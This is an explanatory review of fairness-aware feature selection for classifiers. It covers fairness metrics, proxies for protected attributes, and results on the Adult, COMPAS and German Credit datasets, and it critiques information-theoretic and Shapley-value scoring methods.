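# Fairness-aware feature selection: methods, their need for protected attributes, and the cost in accuracy

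## Features, protected attributes and measures of fairness

Fairness-aware feature selection means choosing a predictive model's inputs so that the model stays accurate while treating groups such as races, sexes and age groups more equally. A lender predicting which applicants will repay a loan might know each applicant's income, repayment history and postcode. Each of these is a feature, an input variable that a model may use. Income and repayment history are clearly relevant to repayment. Postcode may improve the prediction too, but where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, it also reveals something about the applicant's race. *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues, 2021) cites redlining, the decades-long denial of banking, insurance or health care to residents of certain US neighbourhoods, as a case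 where postcode stood in for race.

Dropping the postcode can harm the people the lender meant to protect. It may hold information about repayment that the other two features lack, and a less accurate model makes more mistakes, some of them about those people. To choose fairly, the lender has to work out how much accuracy the model would lose without each feature and how much that feature adds to the difference in treatment between groups. Khodadadian and colleagues measure both effects, combine them into a score, and remove features that add much to discrimination but little to accuracy. Whether a feature should be removed depends on the other features in the model. If income and repayment history already provide most of the postcode's information about repayment, the model would lose little accuracy without the postcode.

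### Ordinary feature selection

Feature selection, which predates research on fairness, means choosing a subset of the available features without changing their values. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) lists the aims of feature selection as better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process behind the data. The task is difficult because the number of possible subsets grows rapidly with the number of features. A lender can try all seven non-empty subsets of three features, but twenty features have 1,048,575. Methods differ largely in how they avoid trying every subset.

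A filter method scores features from the data alone, before anyone trains a model. The score may be the correlation between a feature X and the outcome Y, or their mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and the result is zero when the two variables are independent. The lender would compute a score for income, one for repayment history and one for postcode, then keep the features with the best scores. This takes little computation, since twenty features need only twenty scores, but it ignores how features work in combination. Khodadadian and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is positive exactly when two coin flips differ. Neither flip alone has any mutual information with the outcome, but the pair determines it. A filter that scores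 features one at a time would discard both, which is why some filters score whole subsets.

A wrapper method trains a model on each candidate subset of features and judges the subset by the model's performance, such as its error on new data. With many features, wrappers usually search step by step. Forward selection, for example, starts with no features, adds whichever one improves the model most, and repeats. For twenty features, this means training at most 210 models. The selected subset may work less well with a different type of model from the one used in the search.

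An embedded method selects features during training. Guyon and Elisseeff describe training objectives that combine a goodness-of-fit term with a penalty for a large number of variables. The lasso, a common form of linear regression, instead penalises the absolute size of the coefficients. This drives many of them to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding features from the model.

Any of these procedures can take fairness into account. A filter can lower a feature's score for its dependence on race, a wrapper can measure the difference in approval rates between groups along with the error, and an embedded method can add another penalty to its objective.

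Feature selection is only one of the ways a developer can make a classifier fairer. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 341 publications on making classifiers for tabular data fairer. Of these, 123 changed the training data, 212 changed the training procedure and 56 adjusted a finished model, with some doing more than one. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) lists feature selection among the methods that change the data, alongside reweighting, relabelling and feature transformation.

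The other approaches would let the lender keep all three features:

- Reweighing, which *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) describes, gives each past borrower a weight in training that depends on the borrower's group and on whether the borrower repaid.
- Feature transformation replaces the original values with new ones, ideally ones that carry no information about group membership. Income then enters the model as some computed quantity and no longer as a sum of money.
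- Constrained training changes the learning procedure. One version adds a second model that tries to guess the protected attribute from the first model's predictions, and training pushes the first model to make that guess harder.
- Threshold adjustment leaves the trained model alone and sets a separate cut-off for approval in each group.

Feature selection is less flexible than these methods because it can only keep or drop each feature. But the remaining features keep their ordinary meaning, and the lender needs to collect less information about each applicant.

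### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic such as race, sex or age that defines the groups between which researchers measure unfairness. Many papers call it a sensitive attribute. Researchers' choice of attributes mostly follows anti-discrimination law. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, for instance, forbids creditors to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. Experiments tend to treat these attributes more crudely than the law does. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, note that studies of a widely used US census dataset typically merge its five racial categories into white and non-white.

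A proxy is a feature that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected attribute. Postcode is the usual example, though most proxies are less obvious. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, mention visits to the website Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such feature barely helps to predict a person's group, but many together can predict it well. If two groups of equal size differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of several independent, normally distributed features, the best guess at a person's group is right 54% of the time with one feature and 84% of the time with a hundred.

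Proxies complicate feature selection because how much a feature matters as a proxy depends on which other features stay in the model. The lender may drop the postcode and find that a handful of weaker features carry much the same information about race. The lender could instead drop every feature that correlates with race, but Le Quy and colleagues warn that this might drastically reduce the usefulness of the data for prediction.

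### Measuring unfairness

Researchers need a numerical measure of unfairness to compare sets of features. In the definitions of these measures, A is the protected attribute, with A = 1 for the protected group and A = 0 for everyone else. Y is the true outcome, with Y = 1 if the borrower repays, and Ŷ is the model's prediction, with Ŷ = 1 if the lender approves the loan. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing models, calls demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equalized odds arguably the most studied ways of comparing groups.

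The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of people who receive the favourable prediction:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

If the lender approves 70% of one group and 55% of the other, the gap is 15 percentage points. Demographic parity holds when the gap is zero. The prediction and the protected attribute are then independent, so their mutual information is zero.

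The equal opportunity difference concerns only the people who would in fact repay. It is the difference between groups in the true positive rate, the share of those people whom the lender approves:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity as a relaxed form of a stricter requirement, equalized odds. Under equalized odds the groups must also have the same false positive rate, which here is the share of future defaulters whom the lender approves:

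P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds is a case of conditional independence. Given the true outcome, the prediction and the group carry no information about each other. A classifier either meets this condition or doesn't, so papers that report a number measure how far the classifier is from meeting it. Le Quy and colleagues add up the absolute differences between groups in the true positive and false positive rates, which gives a value between 0 and 2.

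The meaning of "false positive" depends on which outcome is labelled positive. When a model predicts something bad, such as default or a new crime, many papers label the bad outcome as positive, so a false positive is a person wrongly marked as a risk. For the lender above, a false positive is a loan that goes unpaid.

Demographic parity and equalized odds generally exclude each other. Let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates of the two groups, meaning the shares of people who would repay, and suppose that equalized odds holds, so that both groups have the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f. A group's approval rate is t·p + f·(1 − p), and subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

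demographic parity gap = (t − f)(p₀ − p₁)

The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if t = f. If t = f, the lender approves future defaulters at the same rate as people who would repay, so the model is useless. In *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove a more general version for any score that has some relation to a yes-or-no outcome.

Base rates can differ considerably in real data. In German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank loans from the 1970s, Le Quy and colleagues found that 27.2% of people over 25 and 42.1% of people aged 25 or younger were bad risks, so the base rates of good risks are 72.8% and 57.9%. A model with t = 0.8 and f = 0.3 in both age groups would satisfy equalized odds but have a demographic parity gap of 0.5 × 14.9, or about 7.5 percentage points. A perfect model, with t = 1 and f = 0, would have a gap of 14.9 points.

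Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it forbids a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. They add that a lender could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. Credit scores from 2003 show a milder form of the problem. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report in *Classification* that when they set thresholds to equalise approval rates across races, the false positive rate was more than three times as high for Black people as for Asian people.

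Equal opportunity and equalized odds have the weakness of assuming that recorded outcomes are correct. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) points out that data on reoffending actually record new arrests, which depend on where and how the police work. A model with equal error rates on such records may have quite unequal error rates in predicting actual reoffending. Both measures also require known outcomes, whereas demographic parity requires only the predictions and the groups. Outcomes are not always available, since a lender, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

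Hardt and colleagues call measures like these oblivious, because they depend only on the joint distribution of prediction, group and outcome, and not on the features. A lender that uses postcodes and one that does not can therefore have identical gaps. We can use the measures to rank feature sets by their results, but not to decide whether it is acceptable to judge people by their postcode at all.

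### Choosing, auditing and predicting

A method may need data on race or sex for any of three purposes, and the purpose determines whose data it needs. In lending, a developer may use race to choose features, by checking how each one relates to race in a sample of past borrowers. A developer may also use race to audit the model, by comparing approvals or errors across races in a test sample. Or race may be an input to the model, in which case the lender needs it for every new applicant.

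A method may need a protected attribute such as race to select features and audit the classifier, but never as an input to the classifier. The method of Khodadadian and colleagues calculates its scores from the joint statistics of the features, the protected attribute and the outcome, while the classifier uses only the features. Where the law permits, a lender could run the method on data from past customers who had stated their race, then leave race off the application form. Experiments often make the same separation. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) excludes the group variable from the training features on all four datasets but uses it to measure unfairness. By contrast, the procedure of Hardt and colleagues, which sets separate thresholds for each group, needs each person's score and protected attribute at the time of prediction.

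Race can still affect a model's decisions when it is left out of the inputs. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied methods that use the protected attribute during training but produce a model that does not take it as an input. They showed that when other features correlate with the attribute, these methods indirectly treat the groups differently, and that they can also discriminate between members of the same group. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) reports strong evidence of this indirect treatment in neural networks trained to satisfy demographic parity. The networks separated people by protected attribute in their last layer, even when the attribute was not an input.

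Feature selection probably leaves less room for a model to even out approval rates by using a proxy to tell groups apart, at least when the model is then trained for accuracy alone. But a wrapper that judges feature subsets by their demographic parity gap could still keep a proxy because it narrows that gap.

### The datasets that recur

The same three datasets appear again and again in the experiments.

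The **Adult** dataset holds 48,842 records from the US Current Population Survey of March 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Studies usually treat sex and race as the protected attributes, and sometimes age.

The **COMPAS** dataset contains records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were scored in 2013 and 2014 by a commercial risk-assessment tool of the same name. The task is to predict whether a defendant will be back in jail for a new offence within two years. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the data to audit the tool for racial bias, and race is the usual protected attribute.

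**German Credit** holds 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany granted between 1973 and 1975. The task is to predict whether the borrower kept to the contract. Only age is usable as a protected attribute, although *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) gives gender or age as the usual choice. Gender is unusable because single men and non-single women share a code, as the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) explains.

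Fabris and colleagues found that the datasets used most in fairness research from 2014 to 2021 were Adult (118 uses), COMPAS (81) and German Credit (35). All three have flaws that limit what results on them can prove, but researchers still use them. They are also the most used datasets in the literature that *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) covers, and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes all three in its tests.

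## Removing the protected attribute and ordinary feature selection

The simplest rule for fairer feature selection is to delete the protected attribute and keep everything else, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. Under the formal definition in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a model complies if the protected attribute is not among its inputs, whatever the other inputs are. A lender's model could therefore use postcodes and still comply, and the lender would not need any data on race.

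In *Assessing and Enforcing Fairness in the AI Lifecycle* (2023), Calegari, Castañé and colleagues classify the rule against using the protected attribute as a form of procedural fairness, which concerns the decision process and the information it uses rather than the outcomes. They give the example of a recruiting tool that receives no data on gender but can still infer it from marital history.

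### How much deletion changes

For a linear model we can work out exactly what deletion achieves. Suppose the lender uses least squares to fit a repayment score to past data, with one feature X and the protected attribute A as inputs:

Ŷ = c + βX + γA

The weight γ is the difference in score between two people who have the same X but belong to different groups. Let d be the average X in the protected group minus the average X among everyone else. The groups' average scores then differ by βd + γ.

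If the lender deletes A and fits the score again, the weight on X changes from β to β + γδ, where δ is the slope in a regression of A on X. The difference in average scores becomes

βd + R²γ

where R² is the share of the variation in A that X explains. The formula also holds for several features, with βd as the sum of their contributions and R² as the share they explain together.

So deleting race removes only part of γ. The previous section described independent features that each differ by a fifth of a standard deviation between two equal-sized groups. With one such feature, R² is 1% and almost all of γ disappears. With a hundred, R² is 50% and half of γ remains.

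Whether deletion narrows or widens the gap depends on the sign of γ. Suppose the other features put the protected group 10 points behind, and R² is 50%. Deletion then narrows the gap from 16 points to 13 if γ is −6, and widens it from 4 points to 7 if γ is +6.

### When a feature means different things in different groups

A positive γ means that the model favours the protected group among people whose other features are the same. This happens when the same value of a feature predicts a better outcome for that group than for others. In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, Reid and O'Callaghan built a synthetic hiring dataset where this was the case. About 66% of the applicants were men, and the model had two features, gender and experience. Women tended to have less experience than equally suitable men, as might happen if more women had taken long leave to raise children.

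A model that used gender and experience correctly predicted 77% of past hiring decisions, and women made up 27% of the people it selected. Without gender, its accuracy fell to 74% and the share of women to 17%. The first model gave men a negative weight, which offset their greater experience. The second model lacked this correction, so it ranked suitable women alongside less suitable men. Removing gender also did not hide it completely, because experience alone predicted it with 66% accuracy.

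Reid and O'Callaghan designed the data to produce this result, so it shows only that deletion can backfire. They think deletion could either help or backfire on real data. Calegari and colleagues are less cautious, concluding that omitting the protected attribute reduces accuracy and does not reduce discrimination.

Dropping the strongly correlated features as well, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls suppression, would lower R². But in the hiring example, it would remove experience, leaving the model nothing to predict from.

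### Selectors that ignore fairness

Ordinary feature selection also removes features, but it removes those that add little to prediction. Two software-engineering studies from 2021 examined how this affects fairness. *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness* (Zhang and Harman, 2021) found that larger feature sets improved fairness by 38% on average and also improved accuracy. More training data did not improve fairness, and could reduce it when the model had too few features. The hiring example suggests one possible reason. With a feature for career breaks, a model could interpret women's experience correctly without knowing anyone's gender.

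Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, studied feature selection as one of the steps that prepare data for a classifier. They took 37 pipelines from earlier studies. Each pipeline was a series of such steps followed by a classifier. To measure a step's effect, they trained the pipeline with and without it and compared the two sets of predictions for the same people. For each group, they counted the predictions that the step changed to favourable, subtracted those it changed to unfavourable, and divided by the size of the group. The difference between the two groups' results was the step's effect on the demographic parity gap. They made similar calculations for other fairness measures.

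They then tested three selectors from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, with several types of classifier. All three are filter methods that score each feature separately:

- SelectKBest keeps a fixed number of features, those with the highest scores.
- SelectPercentile keeps a fixed percentage of them.
- SelectFpr keeps every feature that passes a significance test for association with the outcome. The name refers to the false positive rate of this test and has nothing to do with the classifier's errors.

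Biswas and Rajan found that selecting a subset of features often increased unfairness on the Adult, German Credit and bank marketing datasets. They suggested that a feature that encodes unfairness can dominate the predictions once other features are removed. SelectFpr had little or no effect, which they attributed to its gentler pruning. It keeps features that pass a significance test, and in a large dataset even weak associations pass, so it may discard very little.

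Biswas and Rajan's measure shows how far a step shifts predictions towards one group, not the gap that remains afterwards. A selector can therefore have a large effect on this measure while narrowing the overall gap, as happened in one of the German Credit pipelines. Without data preparation, the classifier gave women a good credit rating 11.7 percentage points less often than men. The full pipeline, which used SelectKBest and principal component analysis (which replaces features with weighted combinations of them), gave women a good rating 0.5 points more often than men. Principal component analysis alone did not produce the change, so Biswas and Rajan attributed it to SelectKBest, which had moved 3.6% of the men and 1.1% of the women from good credit to bad.

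I would not put much weight on that example.

The two German Credit pipelines that combined these steps had accuracies of 64% and 66%, lower than the 70% from approving everyone, since 700 of the 1,000 loans were good. As the previous section explained, German Credit also does not record sex reliably, which weakens any comparison of men and women based on it.

### Testing the findings on neighbouring datasets

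A finding about feature selection may hold on one dataset and fail on another that differs only slightly. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested for this with synthetic variants of six real datasets: Adult, COMPAS and four others on bank marketing, law school results, student grades and heart disease.

Monjezi and colleagues began by fitting causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects, to each dataset. The data often don't determine the direction of every arrow, so one dataset can yield several equivalent graphs. On Adult, one algorithm left the direction of two arrows undetermined, which allows up to four graphs. One of these arrows connects gender and occupation. Monjezi and colleagues treat both directions as defensible, though it is hard to see how a person's occupation could affect the sex in their census record.

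For each graph, they made 1,000 versions with slightly different arrow strengths and used these to generate synthetic people. They rejected any who were too far from the real data. On Adult, about 40% of the synthetic people passed with the least successful of three fitting algorithms, compared with almost none when the arrow strengths were random.

They then trained classifiers on the synthetic datasets, with and without a practice, and measured how the practice changed the equal opportunity difference. A search program looked for pairs of neighbouring datasets on which the effects of the same practice differed most. The practices included the three scikit-learn selectors and deletion of the protected attribute. SelectKBest discarded at most half of the features. SelectPercentile kept the top 10%, or one feature out of ten on Adult.

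On the original datasets, the three selectors changed the equal opportunity difference by at most 0.05. The change from deleting the protected attribute ranged from −0.09 on Adult to +0.05 on the heart disease data. The effects were often larger on neighbouring datasets. When Monjezi and colleagues dropped other features from Adult at random, the gap tended to widen under one graph, as Zhang and Harman's finding would suggest, but narrowed every time under an equivalent graph.

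They report that when the sex attribute was deleted from the Adult dataset, the equal opportunity difference fell by 0.13 under one graph and rose by 0.09 under an equivalent one. These two figures are doubtful because their results table gives different values for Adult, but the text and the table agree that the effect depended heavily on the graph.

SelectFpr was more stable than SelectPercentile, which fits Biswas and Rajan's explanation that harsh pruning harms fairness. But it still raised the equal opportunity difference by 0.06 on one neighbour of the bank marketing dataset.

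Monjezi and colleagues also changed the share of positive outcomes to imitate how populations change over time. In US census data, for example, the share of people with incomes over $50,000 was 30% in 2015 and 39% in 2016. After they changed the share of positive outcomes, SelectKBest raised the equal opportunity difference on the heart disease data by as much as 0.16, and SelectFpr by as much as 0.12.

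The search was designed to find extreme cases, so these results do not show what a developer should expect on a typical dataset. The heart disease graphs are also based on only 297 patients. The causal models are linear and assume that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones, an assumption that is unlikely to hold for data on income or crime. Still, the experiment is good reason not to assume that using more features is generally fairer or that SelectFpr is generally safe.

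### Why discarding features can create inequity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, approached the question mathematically. In their model, a decision-maker ranks applicants by a score and admits a fixed share of them from the top. Each applicant has a profile x of yes-or-no features and belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. The proofs rest on three main assumptions:

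- An applicant's true merit f(x) depends only on the full profile. Two people with the same profile have the same merit, whatever their group.
- The disadvantaged group is relatively rarer among profiles of higher merit. If μ(x, g) is the share of the population that has profile x and belongs to group g, then whenever f(x) > f(x′),

  μ(x, advantaged) / μ(x, disadvantaged) > μ(x′, advantaged) / μ(x′, disadvantaged)

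- Different sets of applicants do not have exactly the same average merit by coincidence.

When the decision-maker discards a feature, applicants who differ only in that feature become indistinguishable, and the decision-maker assigns each of them the average merit of their pool. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by its efficiency, the average merit of the people admitted, and its equity, the share of those people who come from the disadvantaged group.

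Their first theorem is that every simplification of this kind is strictly improvable, meaning that some other rule does at least as well on both efficiency and equity at every admission rate, and better on both at some rate. Their second theorem is that adding group membership to a simplified rule that ignores it makes the rule more efficient and less equitable.

A small example of theirs has two features and two groups of equal size. Applicants with both features have a merit of 1, and everyone else has a merit close to 0. Suppose that 90% of the advantaged group have the first feature and 80% have the second, independently, while in the disadvantaged group the figures are 10% and about 20%. Then 37% of all applicants have both features. If the decision-maker admits 37% of applicants, four possible rules give these results:

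| Ranking rule | Average merit of those admitted | Share from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 1.000 | 2.7% |
| First feature only | 0.740 | 10.0% |
| First feature, but disadvantaged applicants with both features come first | 0.742 | 10.6% |
| First feature and group membership | 0.800 | 0% |

The third rule yields higher average merit and a larger disadvantaged share than the second, as the first theorem implies. The advantage is small at this admission rate but large at lower ones. At a 1% admission rate, everyone admitted under the third rule is disadvantaged and has a merit of 1, while those admitted under the second still have an average merit of 0.74, and 10% of them are disadvantaged.

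However, the third rule uses group membership. Restoring the second feature without using group membership would cut the disadvantaged share from 10% to 2.7%. The theorem therefore does not imply that a model with more features is fairer, and it offers little help to a lender that may not use race. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow group membership in their analysis partly because the groups need not be legally protected ones. They could be people from richer and poorer areas, for instance, and many selection processes already consider such differences.

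The fourth rule illustrates the second theorem. Among applicants with the first feature, 80% of the advantaged group also have the second, compared with 20% of the disadvantaged group. A decision-maker who cannot see the second feature and cares only about merit will use group membership in its place. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that stops reading application essays. Disadvantaged students with excellent essays lose a way to show their ability, and if such essays are rarer in their group, the college gains a reason to count their background against them.

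They see a similar pattern in "ban the box" policies, which prevent employers from asking about criminal records. In a field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks increased after these policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see criminal records relied more on race.

In these cases, group membership lowers a disadvantaged applicant's score, so γ is negative and deleting the protected attribute helps the group. In Reid and O'Callaghan's example, γ is positive and deleting the attribute hurts the group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's first assumption rules out that situation when the model has the full profile, because a woman in the hiring example is more suitable than a man with the same experience. A lender has to estimate γ to know whether deletion would help or hurt, which requires data on the race of past borrowers.

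## Scoring features by statistical dependence

A lender that knows the race of past borrowers can do more than decide whether to delete race. It can measure how strongly each remaining feature depends on race, set this against how strongly the feature depends on repayment, and keep the features with the best balance. In its simplest form, this is a filter whose score for a feature X is

score(X) = (1 − λ) D(X, Y) − λ D(X, A)

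where D is a measure of dependence such as mutual information, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on fairness. Suppose the mutual information with repayment is 0.15 bits for repayment history, 0.12 for postcode and 0.10 for income, and the mutual information with race is 0.01, 0.08 and 0.03. A lender that wants two features and sets λ to 0 keeps repayment history and postcode. Once λ passes about 0.29, income replaces postcode.

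Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, tested a filter of this kind at the credit-reporting company Experian. They ranked the features by mutual information, by an F-test and by importance in a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), then combined the three ranks with weights of 0.15, 0.15 and 1. They did this once with the outcome as the target and once with the protected attribute, and combined the two results using λ. Implementations should follow the paper's text, because its pseudocode swaps the two weights and omits the minus sign.

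Jones and colleagues kept 8 or 12 features, trained a random forest on them, and compared the results with those of other fairness methods on three real and four synthetic datasets. They judged feature selection comparable to the other methods that change the data. But in sixteen combinations of dataset and approval rule, feature selection never produced the most accurate model among those whose approval rate for one group was more than 80% of the rate for the other. The test was also mild, because keeping 12 features removes only two of the 14 in their version of Adult and none from one of the synthetic datasets.

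### Features that reveal a group only together

Scoring features one at a time can miss a proxy, just as it can miss features that predict the outcome only in combination. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coins, and let the protected attribute A be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. Neither coin alone gives any information about A, but the pair determines it, so the filter keeps both features even though together they are a proxy for A.

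Suppose the coins are two yes-or-no facts about a borrower, and that 40% of borrowers repay when neither is true, 60% when both are, and 70% when exactly one is. Considered alone, each fact raises the repayment rate from 55% to 65% and is unrelated to A, so a filter that uses mutual information favours keeping both. If the lender then approves everyone whose estimated chance of repayment is above 65%, it approves all of one group and none of the other. With only one of the two features, the groups would have the same approval rate under any cut-off.

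*A Review of Partial Information Decomposition in Algorithmic Fairness and Explainability* (Dutta and Hamman, 2023) gives the digits of a US zip code as a more realistic example, since together they can reveal something about race that no single digit does. Checking pairs of features too would not solve the problem, because the exclusive-or of three coins is independent of every pair of them. A random forest trained on all the features can pick up some combinations, so Jones and colleagues' filter may be less vulnerable than one that uses mutual information alone.

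### Coefficients for sets of features

Khodadadian and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring sets of features. They use partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two variables R₁ and R₂ give about a third variable T into four parts. One part is unique to R₁, another is unique to R₂, and a third is shared, like the information about race that a zip code and a county both contain. The fourth is synergistic, which means it is available only when R₁ and R₂ are known together, as with an encrypted message and its key.

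The decomposition needs a further definition because mutual information alone does not determine the size of each part. Khodadadian and colleagues define the unique information in R₁ as the smallest value of I(T; R₁ | R₂) across all joint distributions of T, R₁ and R₂ that match the real data on the pairs (T, R₁) and (T, R₂). The shared information is I(T; R₁) minus the unique information.

For a set of features X_S, their accuracy coefficient is

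v_acc(X_S) = I(Y; X_S | A, X_rest)

where X_rest is all the other features. This is the information about the outcome that would be lost if the set were removed. Khodadadian and colleagues rejected I(Y; X_S) because it gives full credit to a feature that merely copies another. They rejected unique information because it gives no credit to features that predict the outcome only in combination.

The accuracy coefficient treats the protected attribute A as known, although the classifier will not use it. If postcode predicts repayment only because it reveals race, it adds nothing once race is known, so its accuracy coefficient is zero. That may be desirable for fairness, but the coefficient can then understate how much accuracy a lender would lose by dropping postcode.

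The discrimination coefficient is a product of three quantities:

v_disc(X_S) = SI(Y; X_S, A) × I(X_S; A) × I(X_S; A | Y)

SI(Y; X_S, A) is the information about the outcome that the features share with the protected attribute. I(X_S; A) measures how well the features reveal the group, and I(X_S; A | Y) measures how well they reveal it among people with the same outcome. The coefficient is the product of these three terms, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Khodadadian and colleagues chose a product because they did not want to call a set of features discriminatory if it was irrelevant to the outcome, independent of the group, or independent of the group given the outcome. When a classifier's prediction takes the place of X_S, I(X_S; A) is zero under demographic parity and I(X_S; A | Y) is zero under equalized odds.

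In the coin example, each coin has a discrimination coefficient of zero, but the pair has a coefficient of about 0.029, so the measure detects the proxy. The developer still has to use the pair's coefficient to make a decision about each coin.

### Averaging over subsets with Shapley values

Khodadadian and colleagues do this with Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. (Other researchers apply Shapley values to the predictions of trained models.) If there are n features and v(T) is the coefficient of a set T, the Shapley value of feature i is

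φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where the sum runs over every set T that does not contain i. This is the average amount that the feature adds when the features join the set one by one in random order. The values of all the features add up to the coefficient of the full set.

*Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) gives an example of a feature that reveals group membership only in combination with another. A student's score in one course is the sum of ability U and group membership Z, both fair coins, and the score in a second course is U alone. An admissions office can recover Z exactly by subtracting the second score from the first. The score Z + U gives half a bit of information about Z by itself and a full bit if U is already known, so its Shapley value is the average of the two,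 3/4 of a bit. The score U gives nothing by itself and half a bit if Z + U is already known, so its Shapley value is 1/4 of a bit, whereas a filter that scores features one at a time would give it zero.

After computing Shapley values for both coefficients, Khodadadian and colleagues combine them into one score per feature:

Fᵢ = φᵢ(acc) − α φᵢ(disc)

The developer chooses α, the weight on discrimination, and removes features that score badly.

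But a Shapley value describes a feature's average contribution across many sets, and the developer needs to know the effect of removing it from one particular set. In the coin example, both coins have an accuracy value of about 0.007 and a discrimination value of about 0.015. If α is above 0.5, both scores are negative. A developer who removes every feature with a negative score therefore removes both coins, although removing either one would have closed the gap. Removing one feature at a time and recomputing the scores after each removal avoids this problem, but it multiplies the computation required.

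Averaging also brings back the problem of copied features. If two features are identical, either can be removed without losing accuracy, but each receives half of their joint accuracy value. Similarly, a postcode that adds no information about repayment beyond income and repayment history has an accuracy coefficient of zero but a positive Shapley value, because the average includes sets without income and repayment history. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues more generally that Shapley values are a poor basis for feature selection because they may give irrelevant features nonzero importance. *Feature Importance* (2023) adds that the size of a Shapley value has no clear meaning, and questions why a feature's importance should depend on every possible submodel.

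### The results on COMPAS

Khodadadian and colleagues applied their scores to 5,334 COMPAS records, 3,247 of African American defendants and 2,087 of white defendants, with race as the protected attribute. They used five features, each reduced to two or three categories. For example, they grouped prior arrests into none, one to three, and more than three. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the value of α above which a feature's combined score is negative.

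| Feature | Accuracy value (× 10⁻²) | Discrimination value (× 10⁻⁶) | α at which the score is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior arrests | 3.61 | 5.05 | 7,160 |
| Length of stay in jail | 1.83 | 2.31 | 7,910 |
| Age | 1.79 | 6.09 | 2,940 |
| Gender | 0.42 | 1.68 | 2,480 |
| Charge degree | 0.17 | 1.39 | 1,240 |

Age and prior arrests have the highest discrimination values, and prior arrests also have the highest accuracy value. A developer who keeps prior arrests to avoid losing accuracy therefore also keeps much of the measured discrimination.

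The discrimination values are thousands of times smaller than the accuracy values because each is the product of three small numbers, so an α of 1 or even 100 would change nothing. Charge degree is the first feature to get a negative score, when α rises past 1,240. It has the lowest discrimination value but is almost useless for prediction. The choice of α is also hard to justify on principle because accuracy is in bits and discrimination is in bits cubed. Switching from base-2 to natural logarithms would require an α about twice as large to produce the same ranking.

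To check the values, Khodadadian and colleagues trained a classifier with all five features and then with each feature left out in turn. They measured bias by how far the distribution of predictions differed between the two races. Bias was lowest without age or without prior arrests, and error hardly changed without charge degree or gender, which is consistent with the values. The same kind of test on synthetic data also matched the values. These tests support the two sets of values separately, but not the combined score, since they never used it to choose a subset of features.

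Sampling error could also affect these results. Five features with these categories allow 108 profiles, or 432 combinations of profile, race and outcome, which leaves about 12 records per combination. Estimates of mutual information from sparse data tend to be too high. By a standard approximation, the estimate of I(X_S; A) for all five features would average about 0.01 even if they were unrelated to race. The discrimination coefficient of the full set is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. It is the product of three factors, whose geometric mean is therefore about 0.026, so an error of 0.01 in one of them is not negligible. Khodadadian and colleagues give no margins of error for their values.

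### When the discrimination coefficient is zero

Approval rates can differ between groups even when a feature's discrimination coefficient is zero. Suppose a feature helps predict repayment but is independent of the group given the outcome, so I(X; A | Y) and the coefficient are both zero. If the groups have different base rates of repayment, as the age groups in German Credit do, a lender that approves everyone with the feature will still approve one group more often.

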